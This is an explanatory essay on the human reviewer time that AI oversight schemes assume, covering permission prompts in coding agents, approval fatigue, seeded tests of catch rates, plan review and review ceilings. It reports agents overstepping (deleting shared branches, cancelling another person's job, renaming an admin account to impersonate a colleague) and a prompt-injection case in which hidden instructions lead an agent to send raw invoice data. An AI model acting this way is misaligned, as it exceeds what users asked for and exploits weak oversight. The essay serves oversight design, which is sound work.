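# How much overseer time AI oversight schemes assume

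## What oversight asks of a person's time

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicate that a risk needs action. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes such oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. In practice, reliance on people goes well beyond what the law requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation.

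An overseer is a person whose judgement should catch or correct an AI system's mistakes. An oversight scheme is a procedure that sets which actions or outputs the overseer judges, when, and with what effect. This work takes the overseer's time. Gaube and colleagues list available time among the organisational factors that oversight depends on, but the rules that require oversight seldom specify how much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret outputs and approve actions, but include little about whether a person can realistically do so at each decision.

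### Three kinds of scheme

Some schemes have a person approve actions before they happen, usually those of an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in steps, using tools such as a command line. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a typical request. The screen displays a description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can agree, agree and turn off the question for that command, let an automatic mode handle approvals, or refuse. Someone who knows the project can answer this request in a second or two, but would need longer if the command deleted a folder, because they would first have to find out what was in it.

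According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, Claude Code's Manual mode stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. People who answer many approval requests stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Recent versions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

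Other schemes have a person review or rate finished work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant every week. The tutors read anonymised chat logs afterwards, looked for undesirable behaviour and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. If each tutor reviewed five and each student held one conversation a week, the tutors covered about a quarter of the conversations. Developers also use this kind of judgement to train models, by having people score a model's answers and shifting the model towards answers that score well.

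A person can also judge a debate between AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for questions too hard for a person to answer or check directly. In its example, one AI debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge never sees the full list of points for and against each place. If both debaters are strong and look for the flaw in each other's case, a single line of argument should stand in for all the rest, which keeps the reading short. Irving and colleagues still expected a shortage of judges. They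 wrote that "Human time is expensive" and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when nothing happens without them, and *on the loop* when the system runs by itself while they watch and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If nobody responds, a system that requires approval does not act, but one that announces an action and allows a minute for a veto goes ahead, even though the two screens may look almost the same.

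A gate takes some minutes for each item, while live watching requires attention for every hour the system runs, even when nothing happens. A watcher who spots trouble must also work out what is going on before acting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research on remote supervision in which the time available to intervene was consistently among the strongest predictors of how well a person took over, often ahead of experience.

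Baum and Laux also count periodic review as on-the-loop oversight. The statistics tutors worked this way, so their feedback could change how the assistant answered later students but came too late for those who had already read a bad explanation.

A scheme can start with a person approving every output and later have one check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year trial of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. Later, a physician checks only a weekly sample. This change can take longer than planners hope, leaving a scheme short of doctors if its staffing plan assumed light sampling too early. The Utah Office of Artificial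 Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page records that an earlier pilot, for renewing existing prescriptions, was still in its first phase about three months after launch, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request.

### The basic sum

Where people judge items one at a time, two multiplications give the hours a scheme needs and the hours it has:

*Time needed = items × share sent to people × minutes per decision*

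*Time available = people × attentive hours*

Minutes per decision is the time one person needs to judge one item well enough to catch a serious fault. Attentive hours are the hours in a working day when a reviewer can concentrate on judging, which are fewer than the hours on duty.

A hypothetical company has 40 agents that each propose 150 actions a day, and it sends all 6,000 to human reviewers. Its four reviewers can each work attentively for five hours a day, which gives the company 20 hours of review time daily.

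| Time per action | Review needed per day | Reviewers needed | Share four reviewers can cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 seconds | 20 hours | 4 | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 50 hours | 10 | 40% |
| 3 minutes | 300 hours | 60 | about 7% |

Reviewing the actions would take two and a half times the team's available hours at 30 seconds per action, and fifteen times those hours at three minutes per action.

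The effect of a shortage of reviewer time depends on whether agents must wait for approval. If reviewers are in the loop, approving each action before it happens, and take 30 seconds per action, they clear 2,400 of the day's 6,000 actions, and the agents complete only 40% of their planned work. If reviewers are on the loop, monitoring actions that don't wait for approval, the other 3,600 go ahead unseen. The shortage can also stay hidden if reviewers speed up to 12 seconds per action and clear all 6,000. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that such overload can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

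Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds it, the operator must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. They would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, which lowers the share sent to people.

That share is probably the easiest of the numbers to change, but it is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If those shares held for the sample company at 30 seconds an action, reviewing the first system would take 19.6 of the team's 20 hours and reviewing the second would take 14.8. At three minutes an action, both would take far more than 20 hours.

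Minutes per decision are harder to estimate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a research field that consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, so a planner will find few realistic figures. Timing people at work measures the minutes they spend, which may be fewer than the job needs. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code which passes its tests is correct. A planner who based a time budget on those developers would be relying on the same shortcuts.

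### Too few verdicts, or verdicts too late

The sum accounts for throughput, the number of items reviewers can judge in a given period, but not latency, the time one item waits for its verdict. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates the two in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. A scheme can fail because a fixed budget covers too few verdicts or because the verdicts arrive too late. Late verdicts leave agents idle and make training less effective when a model learns continuously from them.

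Adding reviewers fixes a shortage of throughput fairly directly. Ten reviewers would cover the sample company's 30-second checks, and 60 would cover the three-minute ones if the company were willing to pay for them. Adding reviewers does less to reduce latency. It shortens the wait for a free reviewer (queues form even when there are enough reviewers for the daily total, because requests arrive in bunches), but it doesn't make each review faster. If an agent takes 150 actions a day and needs a three-minute verdict before each next step, it would still wait seven and a half hours a day even if a reviewer were always free. A larger day shift also doesn't help with a request that arrives at three in the morning.

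Changing the scheme helps more. When the Utah acne pilot moves from prior approval to daily review, the physician may not save any time if he or she still reads every prescription. The patient no longer waits, but a bad prescription reaches the patient before the physician sees it. Some actions happen too fast for anyone to correct, and Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in an autonomous vehicle. People can still adjust the braking thresholds beforehand, and the time this takes does not grow with the number of times the car brakes.

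### The budget per action

Shlegeris's main argument is about the time oversight takes. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of assessing an AI system's actions that still work when the system is very capable, and they tend to illustrate it with actions that no human could understand. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is one where a person could eventually understand any single action, but the system takes too many for people to investigate each one for that long. Someone therefore has to decide how much time reviewers spend on each action, and that limit determines how subtle a fault they can find. For the sample company, the limit is 12 seconds.

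A reader of the post asked what understanding an action would involve, and the reply gave code review as an example. An agent fixes a bug, runs some tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. That may mean reading the surrounding code, the tests the agent added and the record of its earlier steps. The reviewer needs to know how good this fix is, but not what the best possible fix would be. Twelve seconds is too short for such a review, though an afternoon might well be enough.

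If human verdicts cost too much, collecting fewer and better ones becomes a serious option. For training, Shlegeris suggests that developers might do best to collect far fewer verdicts and spend much more on each, if larger models turn out to learn more from each one. The same trade-off applies in daily use. If the sample company sent 300 of its 6,000 actions to people, each would get four minutes, and the remaining 5,700 would get no human attention. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the company picks the 300.

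Shlegeris acknowledges a limit to the argument. Some actions could be so subtle that judging a single one would cost more than the entire AI project, which makes judging them impossible in practice. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come earlier, from systems not much smarter than people, whose dangerous actions a full investigation would expose. That forecast becomes weaker as models become more capable than the people who check them. Mitchell and colleagues add that some questions, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be effectively unanswerable because the relevant details are spread across components that change or disappear, and extra time does little for a reviewer who lacks those details. For ordinary work such as code changes and repeat prescriptions, treating oversight as a question of cost still looks right. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers more time on the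 same items and counting what else they catch. Shlegeris suggests similar research and names the search for deliberately hidden flaws in code as one place to start.

### The order of work

A planner budgeting overseer time for a scheme should first count the decisions it requires, from logs if the system is already running, and then estimate the minutes each one needs. The estimate should allow enough time to catch a serious fault, not just to pass a typical harmless item. The planner should next find out how much worse decisions get when overseers rush, because a manager will eventually propose halving the estimate. Comparing the time needed with the time available should come last, because a planner who does it first will be tempted to choose whatever number of minutes makes the two match.

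Then the scheme needs a fallback for when a human answer does not come in time. Gaube and colleagues list what happens when effective oversight is infeasible among the fundamental open questions, so there is no standard solution to copy. The last step is to test the result. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors among real requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they miss too many, the estimate of minutes is the first thing to revisit.

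## Approving an agent's actions one by one

In a coding agent, a language model proposes an action, such as a shell command, the surrounding program runs it, and the model reads the result before proposing the next. A permission prompt interrupts this loop just before the action runs. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Code first checks each proposed action against a set of rules. File reads inside the project folder, read-only commands, and actions the user has allowed in advance run without a prompt. In Manual mode, most other actions need a person's approval.

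One task can produce dozens of prompts because the user requests an outcome but is asked to approve the individual actions needed to reach it. Suppose someone tells an agent to fix a bug in a payment page. The agent might edit four files, install a missing package, run the tests, see two fail, edit again, rerun the tests and upload the result. Most of these steps can trigger a prompt. The agent can't request every approval at the start because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

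### What an informed answer takes

To answer an approval prompt properly, a user has to know what the command does, what it will affect on this particular system, and whether it falls within what they asked for. The last is often the hardest to judge. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent issued a command deleting them from the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Either command would look ordinary in an approval prompt, and the user would refuse it only if they noticed that it went further than their request.

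Sometimes the approval screen doesn't show the facts that matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Partway through, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An overseer would have to look back several steps to find out what the file contains.

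Step-by-step approval therefore assumes that the overseer gives every prompt a fresh, informed reading, even the hundredth. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 16 seconds over a bare prompt and 39 seconds over one that came with a full log of earlier steps. At those speeds, a hundred prompts a day would take about 27 minutes without the log and 65 minutes with it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, or about four hours per working day. Reviewing a hundred prompts with the log would therefore take up about a quarter of the time they spend in a tool that people adopt to save time.

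### What people do instead

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its August figure was 97%. An approval rate is weak evidence of how much attention users pay, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad in practice.

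The 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions gave a slightly more flattering picture. Some 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look harder at requests to write, to delete or to raise the agent's privileges.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or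 worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

### One dangerous command among many

Surveys can't measure how many dangerous requests people approve. Anthropic measured this with a seeded test, which plants a known fault among ordinary prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

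The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier (its reviewing model) blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed would see far fewer prompts and might pay more attention to each, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

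Parts of the study's design probably made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose, so approving a risky command was somewhat reasonable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret, because each tester met only one planted command. The two figures therefore come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue is the most likely explanation for at least part of the drop, but the published figures don't isolate its effect.

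Other features should have made the task easier. The command was clearly dangerous, whereas the branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log was a plausible misreading of a real request. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which most people at work don't feel each time they approve an action.

Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. It had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it says that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The classifier did worse in Anthropic's own earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking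 people to click OK every few steps won't keep them safe. But he pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in text that the agent reads.

Two smaller experiments found much higher human catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The group that approved every action separately stopped about 60% of the overreach. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a bare prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests.

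| Experiment | Unsafe requests each person saw | Share of unsafe requests stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 | about 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic, all testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 1 per session | about 5% |

People may look harder for faults when they keep finding them, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. For example, Yan's participants had just practised judging examples of risky actions. Still, nearly all requests in daily use are harmless, so daily use is more like Anthropic's sessions than the other two. A planner without local measurements should probably assume a catch rate of 5% to 17%, and a higher one only with evidence.

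The sample company in the previous section has four reviewers, who clear 6,000 actions a day at 12 seconds each. Each reviewer answers 1,500 requests a day and passes the fiftieth within ten minutes. If six of the day's actions were dangerous and the reviewers caught 5% of them, they would stop only about one every three days.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a seven meant something like deleting rows from a live company database. Harm rated seven or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged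 sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Selection could explain some or all of this gap. Auto mode was not yet the default, so most people using it had chosen it, and they may have been more experienced or have kept their agents away from live systems. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If a blocked attempt is enough to flag a session, auto mode will have many flagged sessions in which no harm occurred, and its share of harmful ones will fall even if the number of accidents stays the same. Many users have also written broad rules that let commands through without a prompt, so some of the harm in "manual" sessions may not be evidence of how people answer prompts.

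The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, for instance if people save auto mode for longer and riskier jobs. Anthropic's article gives no session counts or breakdown by type of user, so we can't tell which effect is larger. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence. Randomly assigning users to the two modes and counting all serious harm, flagged or not, per thousand sessions would settle the question.

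### Too little time, or the wrong unit

People might approve dangerous actions because they lack the time to read each request, in which case a scheme needs more reviewers or fewer requests. Or single actions might be the wrong thing to review, and people would use the same hours better by reviewing something else, such as the agent's plan.

Time pressure plays a part. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said "I'm not going to read anything". Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers who took longer approved fewer unsafe requests, but this may not be further evidence of the effect of time pressure. Their experiment compared four versions of the prompt, with 20 people on each.

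| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 16 seconds | 55% | 92% |
| Exact details of the action | 23 seconds | 43% | 90% |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 seconds | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 33 seconds | 24% | 86% |

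The reviewers with the short description had little to read, and another 20 seconds would not have told them what was in report.csv. The last version took less time to review than the log and may have worked better, although with so few reviewers the difference between the two could be chance. The information on the screen seems to have mattered more than the time spent reading it. Even with the best version, reviewers approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they did no better than with the log on violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

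Other studies also suggest that time alone is not enough. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without a visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

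Anthropic's August figures also support asking users to approve plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. A plan covers many intended actions before the agent changes anything, and the user can compare it directly with what they wanted. It can also reveal the kinds of problems that developers most often step in to correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

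*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyzes 95 failed agent runs. The fault typically first arose about a fifth of the way through a run, and in 56 runs it was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes per-action oversight as "already showing strain" and lists reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives.

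None of these results measures how often reviewers catch dangerous plans. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different software library or have changed their mind, so the 39% rejection rate is evidence that they engage with plans, not that they catch dangers. The 95 failed runs came from question answering and programming in closed test environments, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system, so these failures weren't about danger either. An AI model did the classifying, and no human has checked its labels so far. The study is stronger evidence for reading plans to avoid wasted work than for reading them to prevent damage.

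Plans also leave out details, so a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a single command (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Any reviewer would have approved that plan. But the agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An approval prompt before the renaming would at least have given someone the chance to object.

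Deciding in advance can make oversight worse. In another of Yan's groups, people set standing rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved or rejected each action individually. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when prompted, and they approved most of the overreach. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the time saving was not reliable once the time spent setting rules was included.

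On balance, a single action seems to be the wrong unit for most approval requests, and lack of time makes the problem worse. Reviewing the plan is probably a better use of a person's attention, but it can't be the only check. In a sensible arrangement, a person would read the plan, and software would check each action against it and prompt the person only when an action is hard to undo or falls outside the plan. Prompts would then be rare enough for the person to read properly, and they would concern the kinds of action that people already say they examine more closely.

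The sample company's team would have just about enough time for this. Suppose the 6,000 daily actions belong to 150 tasks of 40 actions each. Reading the 150 plans at five minutes each would take 12.5 of the team's 20 hours. The remaining 7.5 hours would cover 150 individual actions at three minutes each, or 2.5% of the total. The five minutes is a guess, and the company would need to plant faulty steps in some plans to find out whether it is enough. The arrangement also relies on the software to pick the right actions for individual review.

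### How often deployed agents stop

The best survey of how often working agents stop for a person is Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, the study of 86 deployed systems mentioned in the previous section. Sixty of the teams answered the question about steps. In 68% of their systems the agent takes no more than about ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. (The finding that 74% rely on human evaluation rests on fewer answers still, from 31 teams.)

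These figures are probably too low for agents at the end of 2026. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed. Users have since given agents more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study in which the longest sessions ran for more than forty minutes without supervision. Experienced users in that study approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, which is closer to monitoring the agent (on the loop) than to approving each action (in the loop).

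A stop in one of these systems also doesn't have to resemble a permission prompt. Pan and colleagues examined 20 systems in depth, and 16 of them follow a sequence of tasks that the developers set in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Someone who steps in after such a sequence reviews a finished piece of work with its context attached, which is easier to judge well than a lone shell command but takes longer.

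The number of steps between stops is therefore only a starting point for a time budget. A 60-step task that stops every ten steps needs six reviews, and one that stops every four steps needs fifteen. If each review takes three minutes, the reviewer spends 18 minutes on the first task and 45 on the second. Two thirds of the teams that answered Pan and colleagues' question about delay said that their users could wait minutes or longer for a response. Many of these systems could therefore fit in one careful review, though perhaps not fifteen.

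## Rating and reviewing finished work

Reviewing finished work usually takes longer than answering a permission prompt because there is more to read, and the time depends on the size of the work. In 2017, people who rated AI behaviour for training watched a few seconds of video. By 2025, reviewers were judging reports that would have taken a professional most of a day to write, and the time per judgement had risen from seconds to almost two hours.

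### Seconds per comparison

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a score to aim for. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, so an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

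The totals stayed this low because people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Their answers trained a second model, the reward predictor, to estimate which clip a person would prefer, and it scored everything else. A system learning to play Atari games needs thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone could have watched in full.

Training could also tolerate some mistakes by raters. Christiano and colleagues built the predictor on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, and random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of answers. Errors don't cancel out when all the raters share the same misconception, or when someone is approving a payment system before launch and one wrong verdict is enough to cause harm. A planner should therefore be wary of using a training project's seconds per rating to budget for catching serious faults.

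### Splitting a book into pieces

For longer work, even a rough rating can take a day or more. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained an OpenAI model to summarise whole books, mostly novels of more than 100,000 words. Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book, and more than an hour after that to summarise it. The team split the job into parts so that nobody had to read a whole book during training.

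A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically ten to thirteen at a time, and the model summarises the joined text. This repeats until a single summary covers the book. Three rounds of joining are enough for books of several hundred thousand words. The model also gets the summaries of what came before, since a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone.

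At every level, raters read a short text, either a passage from the book or a stack of summaries, and compare the model's attempts at summarising it. A passage took about two and a half minutes to read, and each comparison took another minute and a half. Raters usually made three comparisons per reading, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that the hours spent on their roughly 100,000 comparisons and sample summaries would have been enough to read and summarise at most 2,000 whole books.

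Judging each summary only against the text directly below it saved time, but it meant that a rater comparing summaries of summaries could not tell when a lower one was wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only the same passage could easily have missed the mistake.

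Other faults show up only across the whole book. A detail in a mystery may matter only because of the ending, and resentment between two characters may build through remarks that are each too small for a chapter summary. A reviewer could therefore approve the summary of every piece and still end up with a poor summary of the book. The ratings are consistent with this. Summaries of full books scored significantly lower than summaries of pieces at any level, partly because errors accumulate from one level to the next. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries received six points out of seven, and its book summaries were on average clearly worse than human ones.

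People still had to read the books to check whether splitting the task had worked. Two raters read each of 40 recent books, which comes to about 960 hours at 12 hours a book. Splitting made the training judgements quick, but it didn't shorten this final check. Anyone who adopts it should probably reserve some time for reviewing whole pieces of work.

The same problem affects agents' logs. In the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, the median gap between the original fault and its visible symptom was two thirds of the run. A reviewer who gets one segment will often see the cause or the symptom but not both. Reading the whole log would have given them a better chance, since 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, according to the AI model that labelled them. But the study left out seven logs longer than 200,000 characters, on the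 grounds that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass.

### The ceiling that review sets

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, has the best figures on how long it takes to review professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Others in the same occupation then ranked finished deliverables without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review it.

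Those two numbers limit how much time AI can save. If an expert hands every task to a model and reviews every result, each task still takes the expert 109 minutes, even if the model is instant and never wrong. The work can therefore go at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times faster. The sample company's four reviewers, with a combined 20 attentive hours a day, could review 11 such deliverables daily.

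Some drafts fail, and then the expert has to do the task as well. Patwardhan and colleagues write the expected time as

*M + R + (1 − w) × H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the review, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *w* the share of drafts that are good enough. They count a draft as good enough if graders preferred it to the human expert's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times faster than working alone. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the figure rises to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, an expert who tried one draft first was slower than one who ignored the model.

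The formula implies that review saves time only when *w* exceeds (*M + R*)/*H*, which is about 28% here. Models have improved a lot since 2025 and should easily exceed that threshold on many tasks. But the ceiling of 3.7 depends only on the two human times, so better drafts can't raise it unless they are also quicker to review.

Lijo (2026) lists the assumptions behind these figures in *Counting the Bandages*. The ceiling applies only if someone reviews every output, and it uses grading time to estimate review time. The graders were ranking rival deliverables, which differs from checking one report before it goes to a client, and it isn't obvious which takes longer. The times also come from each grader's first attempt at grading a given task, and a second would presumably go faster.

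The figure of 1.12 depends on the harsher assumption that the expert redoes every failed draft from scratch. Lijo calculates that GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times faster if failed drafts took no time to fix, so the true speedup could be anywhere between the two. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the review that human work often gets. If that review also took 109 minutes, the ceiling on the speedup would be 513/109, or about 4.7.

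The assumption that 109 minutes of review catches every fault is more worrying. Two expert graders in GDPval agreed on only 71% of comparisons. Graders can disagree about which report is better without missing a fault, but their disagreement suggests that even a long review by a specialist leaves plenty of room for error.

A manager can always exceed the ceiling by having people review faster. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write without AI. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks more productive if only time is measured, but someone else will have to spend time later dealing with the errors left in the brief.

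Lijo turns this into a small model of how long to check. Say it takes κ minutes on average to find a defect that is there, and the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). A missed defect costs *c* minutes later on, and a repair now costs *r*. The best checking time is then

*V = κ × ln(q/q₀), with q₀ = κ/(c − r)*

where *q* is the share of drafts with a defect, and *q₀* is the share below which checking isn't worth the time. With κ at 5 minutes, a repair at 10 and a missed defect at 600, *q₀* is about 0.85%. If one draft in ten has a defect, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes. If one in a hundred does, less than a minute is enough.

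If a reviewer believes the defect rate is one in a hundred when it is really one in ten, they save about 12 minutes reviewing each draft. But once missed defects are counted, each draft takes 33 minutes more in total. So a budget based on how long reviewers currently take may simply reflect how much they trust the system.

The curve is a convenient assumption, and Lijo tested the effect of trust only on AI reviewers. When the instructions gave a 3% error rate but the true rate was 30%, the AI reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the instructions were accurate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. It is not yet known whether people respond as strongly.

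### Lines of code per hour

Older evidence from computer code shows how reading speed affects what people miss. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work and recorded the defects. Review speed significantly affected the share of defects removed, even after adjusting for the developers' ability. Reviews at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in the code.

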